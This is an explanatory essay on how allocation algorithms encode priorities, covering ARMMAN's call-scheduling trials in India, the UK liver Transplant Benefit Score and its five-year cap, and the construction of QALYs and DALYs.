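ARMMAN and its partners tested the index on real women, which is unusual in this field. Verma and colleagues describe the first trial, which lasted seven weeks and involved 23,003 women in three groups. One group got calls according to the Whittle index, another got them in rotation, and the third got none. Researchers measured how far listening fell below its starting level each week and added up the drops. Compared with no calls, the index reduced this total loss by 32%, while rotation reduced it by 5%, which was not distinguishable from no effect.

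That is a strong argument for choosing carefully. Most calls made by rotation seem to have had little effect on listening, though rotation looks fairer because everyone has the same claim to a call. However much weight Devi should get, a programme with so few callers can't ignore how women respond to calls.

A later trial with 9,000 women compared two ways of training the prediction model. The usual method makes the predicted transition probabilities as accurate as possible, then computes the index from them. Decision-focused learning instead trains the model to produce a schedule that scores well on the objective, even if some of the predictions get worse. Over the trial, the group without calls lost a total of 1,765 woman-weeks of listening. The usual method prevented 181 of these losses, about 10%, and decision-focused learning prevented 560, or about 31%. ARMMAN adopted decision-focused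 learning. The weights now affect the predictions as well as the ranking, because the model is trained to predict a woman's behaviour accurately only where a mistake would lower the total. If ARMMAN changed the weights, it would probably need to retrain the model too.

Listening is only useful if it improves health, so Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues (2025) tested the calls' effect on health in *Beyond Listenership*. They enrolled 34,453 women in three monthly cohorts and randomly assigned them to a group that could get calls or one that couldn't. Months later, interviewers who didn't know a woman's group asked about her health and her baby's care. The analysis compared women who had answered a call with similar women whom the index would have picked in the group that couldn't get calls.

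In the first two cohorts, 31% of the called women were still taking calcium pills after the birth, against 24% of the others. For iron pills the figures were 28% and 23%. The called women also scored better on a question about their baby's birth weight. Dasgupta and colleagues tabulate 22 comparisons, of which only calcium and birth weight pass the usual 5% test of significance, and chance alone would produce about one such result. The evidence that calls change health behaviour is encouraging but thin. The study also had no group chosen by risk, so it can't show whether calling other women would have done more good.

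The third cohort showed no significant difference. Dasgupta and colleagues explain that these women were already listening more than women in the earlier cohorts, and that mMitra repeats its most important advice, so hearing a few more messages taught them little. If that is right, an extra week of listening is worth less to a woman who already listens often, but the reward still counts that week as a full point.

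To be ranked for a call, a woman had to have answered at least one recorded message in the previous four weeks, which showed that her number still worked. This rule cut the study from 34,453 women to 19,970. It makes sense not to call dead numbers, but the rule also gives zero weight to a woman who has lost the use of a shared phone for a month, and ARMMAN counts not owning a phone as a sign of high risk.

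### Learning weights from the staff

Jain and colleagues learned from interviews with ARMMAN staff that the software gave similar priority to women at very different levels of risk. ARMMAN scores risk from 0 to 3, with one point each for low education, low income and not owning a phone, and it had found that the scores correlate closely with eventual health outcomes. Yet a large share of the calls went to women who scored 0 or 1. The staff thought those women had less to gain because they had other sources of help. This is mostly the factual argument for giving Devi a higher weight.

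Knowing that the weights were wrong didn't tell anybody what they should be. Staff had several goals besides reducing risk, and Jain and colleagues found no clear way to turn them all into rewards by hand. They turned to inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from examples of an expert's behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain them. It normally needs complete examples, though, and no expert could write out an ideal schedule for thousands of women. Their method, WHIRL, gets by with a single instruction:

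1. A manager sees which groups of women received calls over the past ten weeks and gives a directive, such as "move calls from risk scores 0 and 1 to scores 2 and 3".
2. The algorithm edits the record of those ten weeks to match, picking at random among the women who qualify.
3. It adjusts a separate reward for each woman in each state until the Whittle index would be likely to produce the edited schedules.
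4. A simulation shows the manager how the new rewards would change who gets calls and who listens. The manager approves them or gives another directive.

Jain and colleagues tried this on data from a 2021 deployment in Mumbai. Of the 7,668 women in it, 2,127 were eligible for calls because they weren't already listening regularly, and ARMMAN made 71 calls a week. In simulations of the next ten weeks, WHIRL's rewards moved many calls to high-risk women, who listened more as a result, while some of the lower-risk women listened less.

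Jain and colleagues tried a simpler approach, setting the weights by hand. They gave every high-risk woman the usual reward of 1 for listening and 0 for not listening, and every low-risk woman a reward of 0.3 whether or not she listened. In the simulation, 388 of the 597 high-risk women had no chance of ever getting a call, compared with only 7 under WHIRL.

The formula for the index explains much of this failure. A woman who adds a reward of 0.3 whether or not she listens has an effective weight of zero, so the planner has no reason to call her. The high-risk women still had equal weights among themselves, so the calls went to those who would respond most, and the rest missed out as before. WHIRL probably did better because its edited schedules spread calls at random across the high-risk group. To reproduce that pattern, the algorithm had to raise the rewards of women who respond less.

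This comparison shows that crude weights can be worse than they look, but it doesn't show that all hand-made weights fail. A multiplier of 1.5 or 2 for high-risk women would still have given the others a chance of a call, and a cap on repeat calls would have spread the calls among more women. WHIRL's rewards are also harder to interpret than a simple multiplier, because they consist of more than 4,000 separate numbers, each of which mixes a judgement about priority with a correction for how the woman responds. A manager can check the resulting schedule but would struggle to say how much any one woman counts.

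The gains in listening were often small. A directive that shifted at most 30 calls a week gave high-risk women 18% more calls, but they listened only 0.3% more. Favouring women who didn't own their phones gave them 54% more calls, and they listened 1% more. The exception was a directive to favour women whose behaviour a call would change most. They got 260% more calls and listened 11% more, which is unsurprising because the plain index already selects for such women.

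The value of a 0.3% gain depends on how the extra listening affects health, which the simulations couldn't measure. They counted messages heard, the same proxy that caused the original complaint. Jain and colleagues wrote that more work was needed before deployment. They also expected managers in different Indian states to give different directives, so two women with the same risk score could get different weights depending on where they live.

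One experiment changed the definition of success instead of the weights. Because mMitra repeats its advice, hearing one message in every three weeks may be nearly as good as hearing all of them. The model recorded each woman's last three weeks, giving eight possible states, and the manager directed calls to women who had missed most of the recent messages. In simulation, fewer women missed all three messages and fewer heard all three, while more heard one or two. This objective is still a sum over women, so the Whittle index still works. It fits the results from the third cohort better than an objective that gives a point for every week a woman hears a message.

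### Equal outcomes, guaranteed calls and typed priorities

*Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Killian, Jain and colleagues, 2023) changes the rule that combines people's rewards. It divides people into groups and maximises either the minimum or the product of the groups' results, instead of their sum. In one example, two groups share two units of help. With $b$ units, Group 1 scores $2b + 1$ and Group 2 scores $4(b + 1)$. Maximising the sum gives both units to Group 2, for scores of 1 and 12. Maximising the product gives each group one unit, for scores of 3 and 8, and maximising the minimum gives both units to Group 1, for scores of 5 and 4.

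Killian and colleagues relax the weekly budget so that it only has to hold on average, which keeps the problem manageable. Their algorithm hands out calls one at a time. When the objective is the minimum, each call goes to the group with the lowest average result. When it is the product, the call goes to the group whose result would rise by the largest proportion. The computing time is roughly that of an ordinary index calculation multiplied by the number of calls and the number of groups, which is practical when there are only a few groups.

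In a simulated maternal health programme with 200 women, 60 calls a week and three groups, these rules lowered total engagement by at most 15%, while inequality between the groups, measured by the Gini index, was two to four times lower. The loss can be larger elsewhere, as in another simulation where two groups barely responded to help and the minimum rule kept sending them resources that would have done more for others.

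A less obvious problem with the product rule is that dividing a group's result by its number of members does not change the rule's choice. This indifference to units is an advantage when each person has a separate reward, but Killian and colleagues found that with groups it made the rule favour small ones. They corrected for this by simulating groups of equal size and then scaling the calls back. Whoever draws the group boundaries is therefore also choosing weights. Within each group the calls still go to the most responsive people. Sood, Jain and Gujar (2024), in *Fairness of Exposure in Online Restless Multi-armed Bandits*, object that this can still be unfair, and the 388 high-risk women in Jain and colleagues' simulation are a good example.

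A fairness constraint addresses that problem by guaranteeing everyone a minimum number of calls. Li and Varakantham (2022), in *Efficient Resource Allocation with Fairness Constraints in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, simulated 100 people and 10 calls a round for 1,000 rounds. Under the plain index, nearly half of the people never got a call, while about 30% got more than 50 each. Their method still calls the people with the highest index values, except that anyone about to miss their guaranteed minimum replaces the lowest-ranked person on the list. A loose guarantee reduced the total benefit only a little, but a strict one reduced it a lot.

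Any guarantee of calls would leave little room for targeting in Mumbai. At 71 calls a week, phoning all 2,127 women once takes 30 weeks and leaves no calls to target. This amounts to calling women in rotation, which did little to increase listening in ARMMAN's first trial. A guaranteed call may also go to someone who would have listened anyway, which is why Killian and colleagues prefer to equalise results.

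ARMMAN already uses a cap, which is easier to afford. According to Dasgupta and colleagues, the deployed system calls each woman at most once, because ARMMAN discouraged repeated calls to women whose listening hadn't changed. The cap stops a few responsive women from receiving dozens of calls and moves the health workers down the list, although it doesn't guarantee they will reach Devi before she drops out.

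Sood and colleagues propose a compromise in which each person's chance of a call is proportional to how much they would benefit. If Asha gains 0.3 and Devi 0.2, Asha gets the call 60% of the time and Devi 40%. Nobody's chance falls to zero, but they still measure benefit by how responsive each person is to a call, so Devi's health risk doesn't count. Their theoretical guarantee covers only one call per round, though they also tested the method with several calls.

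Staff can use language models to set priorities in ordinary words. In *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks*, Behari, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a system in which an official types an instruction, such as to favour low-income mothers, and Google's Gemini Pro writes several possible reward functions as computer code. A simulation of each one shows what share of the listening comes from each age, income and education group. The language model picks the reward function whose results best match the instruction and uses it as a starting point for the next round.

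An instruction can contain two requests that conflict, such as favouring both older women and women with low incomes. In the Decision-Language Model, the language model sets the trade-off between them. Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024) found in *Balancing Act* that its choices were unpredictable. Sometimes it strongly favoured one group, and sometimes it selected a reward when another candidate would have been better for both. An instruction to favour women with low incomes also reduced listening among highly educated women, which nobody had asked for.

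In their alternative, the Social Choice Language Model, the language model still writes the candidate rewards (20 in the experiments) but no longer makes the final choice. A separate component scores every candidate on each request and combines the scores by a rule the user selects: the sum, the product or the minimum. Users can give some requests more weight than others, and can add requests to protect total listening or to leave the other groups as they were.

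*Balancing Act* tests this on simulated programmes with 2,100 women and 210 calls a week. The data on women's listening without calls came from ARMMAN, but the effects of calls were partly invented because there were too few real calls to estimate them well. The new system raised listening in the favoured groups by a combined 13%, against 7% for the Decision-Language Model. When users also asked it not to disturb other groups, unintended shifts fell by about two-thirds and the favoured groups' gain rose to 15%. An extra request should normally make the original one harder to meet, so the rise from 13% to 15% may be partly noise. The same extra request eliminated the Decision-Language Model's gain.

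Most of the extra work is computing, since every candidate needs repeated simulations. Asking a language model to score the candidates from 1 to 5 takes less computing but worked less well. How much total listening is lost depends on the user, who has to ask the system to protect it.

The welfare function in this system combines requests rather than individual women. If the user makes two requests, one to prioritise older women and one to prioritise women with low incomes, the minimum rule protects whichever request is doing worse. It doesn't protect a young woman just above the income threshold unless somebody remembers to add a request that covers her. Separating the final choice from the language model still makes the trade-off visible, so a programme can defend it or change it.

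ARMMAN has yet to report using any of these alternatives for real calls. *PRIORITY2REWARD* (Verma, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets health workers type in their priorities and see the effect on each group, but demonstrates it only in simulation. *Decisions and Deployment*, Verma and colleagues' account of all five years of SAHELI, still gives the reward as 1 for listening and 0 for not listening, and mentions steering by language models only as later research. Risk weights would be much easier to try than a language model, because ARMMAN already has the risk scores. A trial could multiply the index of high-risk women by 1.5 or 2 and then check, as Dasgupta and colleagues did, which women were still taking their calcium pills.

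## Counting only what the data cover: the British liver transplant score

ARMMAN's software counts weeks of listening because the phone system records them. The British system for sharing out donated livers counts days of life, which is much closer to what patients want, but it stops counting after five years.

On 31 March 2025, 781 people were on the UK's liver transplant list, according to NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs it. Until March 2018, livers went to transplant centres by region, and each centre gave them to the patients who seemed to need them most. The National Liver Offering Scheme then introduced a single national ranking for livers from donors who had died of brain injuries, about half of the supply. Livers from donors whose hearts had stopped still go to the nearest centre, where doctors choose the recipient.

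### How the score ranks patients

The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, explains that the health service considered three goals for the scheme. It could give each liver to the sickest patient (need), to the patient who would live longest with it (utility), or to the patient whose life it would extend the most (benefit). The health service chose benefit. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* describes a simulation in which a benefit rule reduced deaths on the waiting list and produced the most years of life.

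The measure of benefit is the Transplant Benefit Score. Whenever a liver becomes available, software combines 21 facts about each patient with seven about the donor, as Drezga‐Kleiminger, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, describe. It predicts how long each patient would survive with that liver and how long without a transplant, and subtracts one from the other:

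$$\text{TBS} = \int_0^5 S_1(t)\,dt - \int_0^5 S_0(t)\,dt$$

Here $S_1(t)$ is the patient's chance of being alive $t$ years after receiving this liver, and $S_0(t)$ is the chance of being alive after $t$ years on the list without one. Each integral is the average time the patient would live within the next five years, so neither can exceed 1,826 days. Published scores are in days, and a patient who dies after four years adds much more to the average than one who dies after a week. The British Liver Trust describes the score more simply, as the difference in the chance of being alive in five years, which would treat both deaths the same.

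The liver is offered first to the compatible patient with the highest score, then to the next if that patient or their doctors decline it. Children and people whose livers have suddenly failed are on separate lists. So are patients with "variant syndromes", who may suffer badly from symptoms such as constant itching without being close to death. The software randomly selects about one liver in ten for this last group and offers it to them in order of waiting time.

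For everyone else, each day within the first five years has the same weight, whoever lives it, and every later day has a weight of zero.

### What a five-year cap does

Suppose Ruth is 62 and Tom is 30. Without a transplant, Ruth would live one more year and Tom three. With one, Ruth would live 12 years and Tom 35. If doctors knew all this for certain, the measured gain would be

$$\min(L_1, H) - \min(L_0, H)$$

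where $L_1$ is the patient's remaining life with a transplant, $L_0$ is their remaining life without one, and $H$ is the horizon, the length of time over which the objective counts benefits.

| Horizon | Ruth's gain | Tom's gain | Who gets the liver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 4 | 2 | Ruth |
| 10 years | 9 | 7 | Ruth |
| 14 years | 11 | 11 | Tie |
| 20 years | 11 | 17 | Tom |
| No cap | 11 | 32 | Tom |

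With a five-year horizon, Ruth's score is twice Tom's, although the liver would give Tom almost three times as many extra years. Both would live more than five years with a transplant, so both get the maximum for survival with one. The difference in their scores depends only on how long each could live without a transplant, and Tom gets lower priority because he could live longer.

Doubling the horizon to ten years would still leave Ruth ahead of Tom. He overtakes her only once the horizon passes 14 years, because until then both are still gaining years or Ruth has only just stopped. A specifier could instead use discounting, which gives distant years less weight without ignoring them as a cap does. If each later year counted for 3% less than the one before, Tom would score about 19 and Ruth about 9.

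The period over which survival is measured can change who gets an organ. In a simulation of lung allocation, the US Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR, 2021) compared measuring survival over one year after transplant with measuring it over five. Patients aged 65 and over received fewer transplants when the simulation used five years.

A longer horizon doesn't always put the youngest first, though. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compares American patients who did and didn't receive livers, over a period long enough to record average survival of more than 12 years. On average, transplants added 4.9 years for patients aged 18 to 29, 6.4 for those aged 30 to 49, 6.3 for those aged 50 to 69, and 3.7 for those aged 70 or older. The youngest gained less than the middle-aged partly because they survived longer without a transplant.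 These averages also have a cut-off, which probably leaves out more of the benefit to the young than to anyone else. Still, they make it doubtful that removing the British cap would simply reverse the ranking.

### Equally ill, but with different scores

Attia, Webb and colleagues measured the age difference in *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* (2024). Seven patient groups later quoted the paper in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). The researchers used blood results and ages from patients whom the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh assessed between December 2002 and November 2023. Of 2,093 patients with chronic liver disease, 1,808 had complete records and were ill enough to qualify for the list. The researchers added synthetic data resembling real patients, calculated everyone's predicted survival, and compared two age groups.

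| Median | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of liver disease (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Doctors calculate UKELD, a British measure of severity, from a few blood tests, and a patient normally needs a UKELD of at least 49 to join the list. The two groups were equally ill by this measure and by two versions of MELD, its equivalent abroad, yet the older patients' median transplant score was nearly twice as high. An older patient could score high enough to expect an offer with a UKELD below 49, while many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60, which indicates very urgent disease. Attia and colleagues found no such priority by age in the American or Eurotransplant systems.

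They mention two possible problems with the predictions: the short follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data. The figures help to separate the effects of the two. The groups' predicted survival differs by 598 days without a transplant but by only 26 days with one. If the software predicted the same survival without a transplant for both groups, their scores would be almost equal, even with the cap. The cap removes the advantage younger patients would get from later years of survival, and the waiting-list predictions then put older patients well ahead.

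Without the cap, a typical younger patient could still overtake a typical older one despite those predictions. The median scores differ by 611 days, so the younger patient would come first if, after the fifth year, the transplant added at least 1.7 years more to their life than to the older patient's.

The waiting-list predictions could be right, since a 65-year-old may well die sooner than a 35-year-old with the same blood results. But they rely on data from before the scheme. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a 2021 paper on the statistical methods, explains that doctors then generally gave livers to the patients in greatest need. Those patients left the waiting-list records just as their risk of dying became high. A model that treats them as ordinary survivors will overestimate how long people can wait.

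The statisticians tried to correct for this by giving more weight to similar patients who hadn't received a transplant, which left wide margins of error. Any remaining bias could differ by age. For example, if doctors used to arrange transplants quickly when younger patients got worse, the records would show few young people dying on the list, and the model would predict that young people can safely wait. More years of follow-up after transplants wouldn't correct that mistake.

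### Why the count stops at five years

Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, quote the developers as saying they capped the score at five years because "data were readily available", while longer follow-up was not. People who set an objective rarely admit so plainly that missing data determined it. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a short public description, says that the scheme should increase the number of life-years gained from transplants and mentions no limit, so the developers would presumably have counted later years if they had had good data on them.

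The five-year limit may partly reflect custom. Patients can join the list only if a transplant would make them more likely to live at least five years. *Survival Benefit‐Based Deceased‐Donor Liver Allocation*, an American proposal for a similar score, also used average lifetime within five years. In its simulations, the score saved more than 2,000 life-years annually.

The shortage of data was real at first. The original model of survival after transplant used records of 3,484 operations from 2006 to 2012, extracted in July 2014, so the earliest patients had about eight years of follow-up and the latest less than two. For the 2021 update, the statisticians had records of 6,261 operations, extracted in April 2021. Anyone who had received a liver before the spring of 2011 could by then have ten years of follow-up, but the statisticians kept the five-year limit.

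Few patients are still waiting after two years, so the working group had little evidence for the later part of the no-transplant curve. To fill the gap, it looked at other registries and known data and drew a curve that seemed clinically realistic. It could have done something similar for survival after a transplant, perhaps starting from ordinary life tables. Estimates for the tenth or twentieth year would have been rough. But leaving those years out has the same effect on the ranking as assuming that a transplant adds nothing after year five, which is surely a worse estimate.

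Limited computing power also affected the model, though probably much less. Until September 2007, the registration form didn't include whether patients were in hospital or receiving kidney support, so about a fifth of the records lacked this information. The statisticians generated 21 plausible values for each gap. Normally they would then have fitted the model 21 times and combined the results, but they judged this too computationally demanding. Instead, they filled each gap with the most common of its 21 values, which treated a guess as a recorded fact.

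Narayanan and colleagues call the five-year cap a target–construct mismatch, meaning that the algorithm predicts one thing (the target) when its designers care about another (the construct). They argue that people who worry about discrimination focus too much on an algorithm's inputs, such as age or race, and too little on what it predicts. The score's developers published and discussed its inputs, but when they listed the cap's limitations in a 2024 paper, they didn't mention that it lowers the priority of younger patients.

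The best-known mismatch of this kind is in the American algorithm that Laufer and colleagues cite, which predicted patients' costs instead of their needs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), which Narayanan and colleagues call a classic. The hospital they studied recorded patients' illnesses as well as their costs, so they could measure how far the scores understated Black patients' needs. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients whom the algorithm automatically flagged for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

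The algorithm's developer confirmed the problem in its own national data. Working with the researchers, it tested a version that predicted a mix of health and cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84%. The records needed for a better target already existed. In the British case, some of the missing data didn't exist yet when the developers chose the cap. That gave them a better excuse, although it weakened every year as data accumulated.

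### What the scheme achieved

The main defence of the score is that fewer people died. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (2024), Allen, Taylor and colleagues compared three rules in simulation, on patients whose data hadn't been used to build the models. One rule used only predicted survival on the waiting list, another used only predicted survival after a transplant, and the third used the difference between them. The third did best on deaths and life-years combined. In the scheme's first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell significantly, patients lived longer from the date they joined the list, and survival after a transplant didn't get worse.

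Allen and colleagues, some of whom helped run the scheme, conclude that it met its objectives. That is fair for those two years, but the change in the formula may not be the only reason. The health service moved from regional to national sharing at the same time, and Narayanan and colleagues suspect that this helped by sending livers to very sick patients in regions where livers had been scarce.

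Later results are less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, reports that before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since the scheme began, the yearly figure has ranged from 6% to 12%, though Covid-19 disrupted part of that period. Survival in the first year after a transplant hasn't changed significantly.

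The score can also be defended as fair. Attia and colleagues note that as livers went from younger to older patients, death rates evened out across the age range. Someone who thinks everybody on the list should face a similar risk of dying while they wait might therefore prefer the present ranking to one that maximises life-years. Reducing deaths on the list was one of the scheme's aims from the start, so defenders didn't invent this argument afterwards. But the argument supports a rule based on need, and a specifier with that aim could have dropped the second prediction and told patients so.

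Counting deaths also misses some of the harm of waiting. A patient who received a liver at 39 told the charities about waiting more than three years and being too ill by the second year to work or do much besides nap on the sofa. That patient survived, so the years of waiting don't appear in the mortality figures.

### Patients with cancer

The score also had problems unrelated to the cap. Its developers fitted separate models for patients with and without liver cancer because the information about tumours came from different records. In a 2023 letter in *The Lancet*, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues reported that the software predicted longer survival on the list for a patient with cancer than for an otherwise identical patient without it. During most of the scheme's first three years, patients with cancer rarely got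 livers through the score.

Each of the two models was simple enough for a statistician to read, but the anomaly appeared only when researchers ran the same imaginary patient through both.

The letter drew two replies, which a reader summarised in a comment under Narayanan and colleagues' essay. Raj and colleagues defended the score by pointing to the fall in deaths on the waiting list. They added that young people with cancer tend to have more stable livers and do poorly after an early transplant, because the cancer comes back. Qu and Schmelzle warned that MELD, which the critics preferred, also has difficulties with cancer. The critics answered in *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm* (Stutchfield, Attia and Rowe, 2023).

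Raj and colleagues give good reasons to be careful about transplanting such patients early, but those reasons don't explain why adding a tumour to a patient's record, and changing nothing else, should lengthen that patient's predicted survival without a transplant.

By then the health service had changed the models. Doctors monitoring the scheme had noticed that few offers went to cancer patients, and in November 2019 the Liver Advisory Group, which oversees liver allocation, agreed to set up a working group, which compared 14 simulations. The position of the survival curve depended heavily on which year's patients the statisticians used as the baseline, a choice that looks purely technical. The original models assigned new patients to the earliest year, 2006 for most patients and 2009 for those with cancer. The revised models, introduced in October 2022, use patients from 2013 to 2016.

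The following May, after a discussion among the scheme's overseers, NHS Blood and Transplant set the effect of being in hospital to zero for patients without cancer, although the statisticians had found it significant. So officials can change what counts in the score without waiting for new data.

### Does automation favour utilitarian rules?

Narayanan and colleagues use the liver score to argue that automation has helped to spread utilitarian rules, because totals are easy to calculate. A committee can agree to maximise years of life. It would have much more trouble agreeing how many points to deduct from patients who damaged their livers by drinking, and any number it picked would meet fierce objections. So the committee leaves drinking out, and because the result looks like a finding from data, people accept it without much argument. Narayanan and colleagues don't oppose utilitarian rules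 as such, but they want the public to choose them democratically, for better reasons than convenience.

The difficulty they describe is mostly political. Livers are allocated one at a time, so none of the rules in this dispute is hard to compute, including one that deducts ten points from a score. Giving the liver to the sickest patient is easier than maximising benefit, because it requires one prediction instead of two. Most national systems roughly follow this sickest-first rule, and Britain's did before 2018. As the reader who commented on the essay pointed out, the old rule was a statistical formula too.

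The liver score is also an odd example of utilitarianism. A utilitarian who wanted to maximise years of life would hardly ignore every year after the fifth. Narayanan and colleagues themselves note that the score mostly measures need, because survival with a transplant, capped at five years, is about four and a half years for almost everyone. The case is better evidence that automation favours whatever is in the database.

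Other moral considerations can sometimes be expressed in numbers too. Somebody had to choose the share of livers, one in ten, that the scheme sends to patients with variant syndromes, whom it ranks by waiting time. That share protects a group that would do badly if they had to compete on survival.

Members of the public seem willing to consider several factors at once. For *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?*, Drezga‐Kleiminger and colleagues surveyed 172 UK adults online. Participants wanted allocation to take account of factors including urgency, life-years gained, age, quality of life and alcohol use, and 76.5% thought that predicted lower alcohol use should count in a patient's favour. The sample was small, and people who agree that drinking matters may not agree on ten points.

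Drezga‐Kleiminger and colleagues explain why blame is hard to put into a formula. Addiction makes drinking less voluntary, genes affect who gets liver disease, and lowering a patient's priority for future drinking punishes them for something they haven't done. The researchers still defend using predictions of future drinking, mainly because a return to drinking is the strongest available predictor of death after a transplant. The formula then includes drinking as a predictor of survival, without any judgement about what patients deserve.

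That gives Narayanan and colleagues some support. A committee can add drinking to a survival model without defending a penalty, so factors that affect survival are easier to include in the score than those that don't. Committees also seem to find it easier to leave a factor out than to take responsibility for the number assigned to it, but the claim that automation itself favours utilitarianism is too strong.

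### From the first warning to the review

In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group told the health service through its official consultation that a five-year cap would underestimate the benefit to younger people. It pointed out that younger patients lose more years of life if they die, and that a long wait can make them lose a career or the chance to have a family. It isn't clear why the developers kept the cap, but Narayanan and colleagues suggest they may not have realised how large its effect would be.

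The issue reached the public in November 2023, when the *Financial Times* reported on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis who had found out about the score by accident. Her doctors knew little about it and couldn't override it, and she had no way to appeal. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. Attia and colleagues' results are a little less absolute, showing that many younger patients needed very urgent disease to be in contention.

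Narayanan and colleagues suggest collecting better data, constraining the algorithm so that recipients' ages match what society thinks fair, or removing age from the formula. They like the third option least, though they think it may be the easiest to defend to non-experts. If age does predict death on the waiting list, removing it would mean that some older patients die waiting.

The health service began a formal review of the scheme, and in April 2025 the seven patient groups asked it to reconsider the weight given to age, to look beyond five years now that more data exist, and to take account of quality of life. A draft was circulating by September. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response from a charity for people with a bile-duct disease that doctors often diagnose in their twenties or thirties, sets out several of its recommendations:

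- The revised scheme should not use age as an unadjusted variable.
- A score based on need should include quality of life and clinical factors beyond UKELD.
- Patients should have a way to appeal.
- Patients and doctors should have a tool for calculating scores.

The first recommendation matters more than it may seem to. Switching from benefit to need would remove the five-year limit on survival after a transplant, but that half of the calculation hardly separates the age groups now. Nearly all of the difference between them comes from predicted survival without a transplant, which measures need, so a needs-based score that used age in the same way would give older patients much the same lead. The wording leaves room for an adjusted form of age, and the choice of adjustment will affect who gets a liver.

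PSC Support was also worried about delay. According to the charity, the draft acknowledged that the health service had failed for more than five years to make changes to the scheme that its advisers had agreed. The charity wanted those changes made before or alongside the redesign. It also wanted hospitals to keep control of livers from donors whose hearts had stopped, because doctors had used these livers to help patients whom the score disadvantaged. It accepted that no validated tool yet exists for measuring quality of life in this setting, so the new score could easily face another shortage of data.

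In December 2025, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe had sat on the working group that updated the score and was also one of the critics who wrote to *The Lancet*.

NHS Blood and Transplant has since changed its priorities for another organ, the heart. It announced on 2 December 2026 that children would get much higher priority for suitable adult hearts from the following week, according to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026). The old rules openly placed children behind adults whenever the donor was 16 or older, and children waited five times as long. Doctors and families had campaigned against those rules.

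## Counting health: quality-adjusted years, disability-adjusted years and epidemic models

The liver score gives a day in intensive care the same weight as a day at work. This matters more when a health service has to choose between hip replacements, antidepressants and cancer drugs than when every candidate needs the same operation. Comparing such different treatments requires a unit that measures both how long and how well people live. Health economists have two, the quality-adjusted life year (QALY) and the disability-adjusted life year (DALY). Health services mostly use QALYs to decide which treatments are worth their price, while global health researchers use DALYs to compare the harm that diseases do.

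### From one patient's choices to a sum over people

One QALY is a year in full health. Analysts rate each state of health on a scale where full health is 1 and death is 0, multiply the rating by the time a person spends in that state, and add up the results:

$$\text{QALYs} = \sum_{t} \frac{q_t}{(1+r)^t}$$

Here $q_t$ is the person's quality of life $t$ years from now and $r$ is the discount rate. With no discounting, ten years at a quality of 0.6 make 6 QALYs.

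DALYs count losses. *Measuring the Burden of Neglected Tropical Diseases* describes them as the gap between a population's actual health and an ideal in which everyone lives into old age in full health. The formula has two parts:

$$\text{DALYs} = \text{YLL} + \text{YLD}$$

Years of life lost (YLL) are the years by which each death was premature, added up over all deaths. Years lived with disability (YLD) are the time people spend with a condition multiplied by a disability weight, which runs from 0 for full health to 1 for death. Someone who lives for 10 years with a condition weighted 0.3, then dies 20 years early, loses (10 × 0.3) + 20 = 23 DALYs. Analysts judging whether a treatment is worth its cost use almost the same arithmetic for DALYs averted as for QALYs gained.

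Pliskin, Shepard and Weinstein (1980), in *Utility Functions for Life Years and Health Status*, asked what a patient's preferences would have to look like for a formula of this kind to describe them. They had in mind decisions such as whether to have coronary bypass surgery, where a patient may have to trade length of life against quality. The QALY formula fits a patient who meets three conditions:

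- Their attitude to gambles over years of life is the same whether those years are healthy or not.
- They trade years for health at a constant proportion. If they would give up two years out of ten to be free of pain, they would also give up four out of twenty.
- They are neutral about risk, so ten certain years are exactly as good as a coin toss between twenty years and immediate death.

Many people would refuse the coin toss. Pliskin and colleagues used a more general formula that allows for other attitudes to risk, and found that people's stated preferences seemed consistent with it. The ordinary QALY keeps the risk-neutral version, which is easier to add up.

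These conditions idealise how one person ranks their own possible futures, and none covers a choice between two patients. *Utilities and Quality-Adjusted Life Years*, a review of both methods, explains that measures of individual preference can be combined into a group measure only with additional assumptions. The usual assumption for QALYs is that one QALY counts the same whoever receives it. This is a value assumption, and a convenient one, because a health service then needs to know only how many QALYs a treatment produces.

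Suppose one treatment would give ten more years to Nadia, who has a disability with a quality rating of 0.5, and another would give ten more years to Owen, who is otherwise healthy. Nadia's ten years count as 5 QALYs and Owen's as 10. If the treatments cost the same and the health service can afford only one, it will treat Owen, even if Nadia wants to live just as much.

Raising Nadia's rating doesn't solve the problem, because it lowers the score for curing her disability. At a rating of 0.5, extending her life by ten years and curing her disability for ten years would each score 5. At 0.9, extending her life would score 9 but the cure would score only 1. The same rating determines the value assigned to prolonging her life and to treating her disability, and advocates for disabled people may want both to be high.

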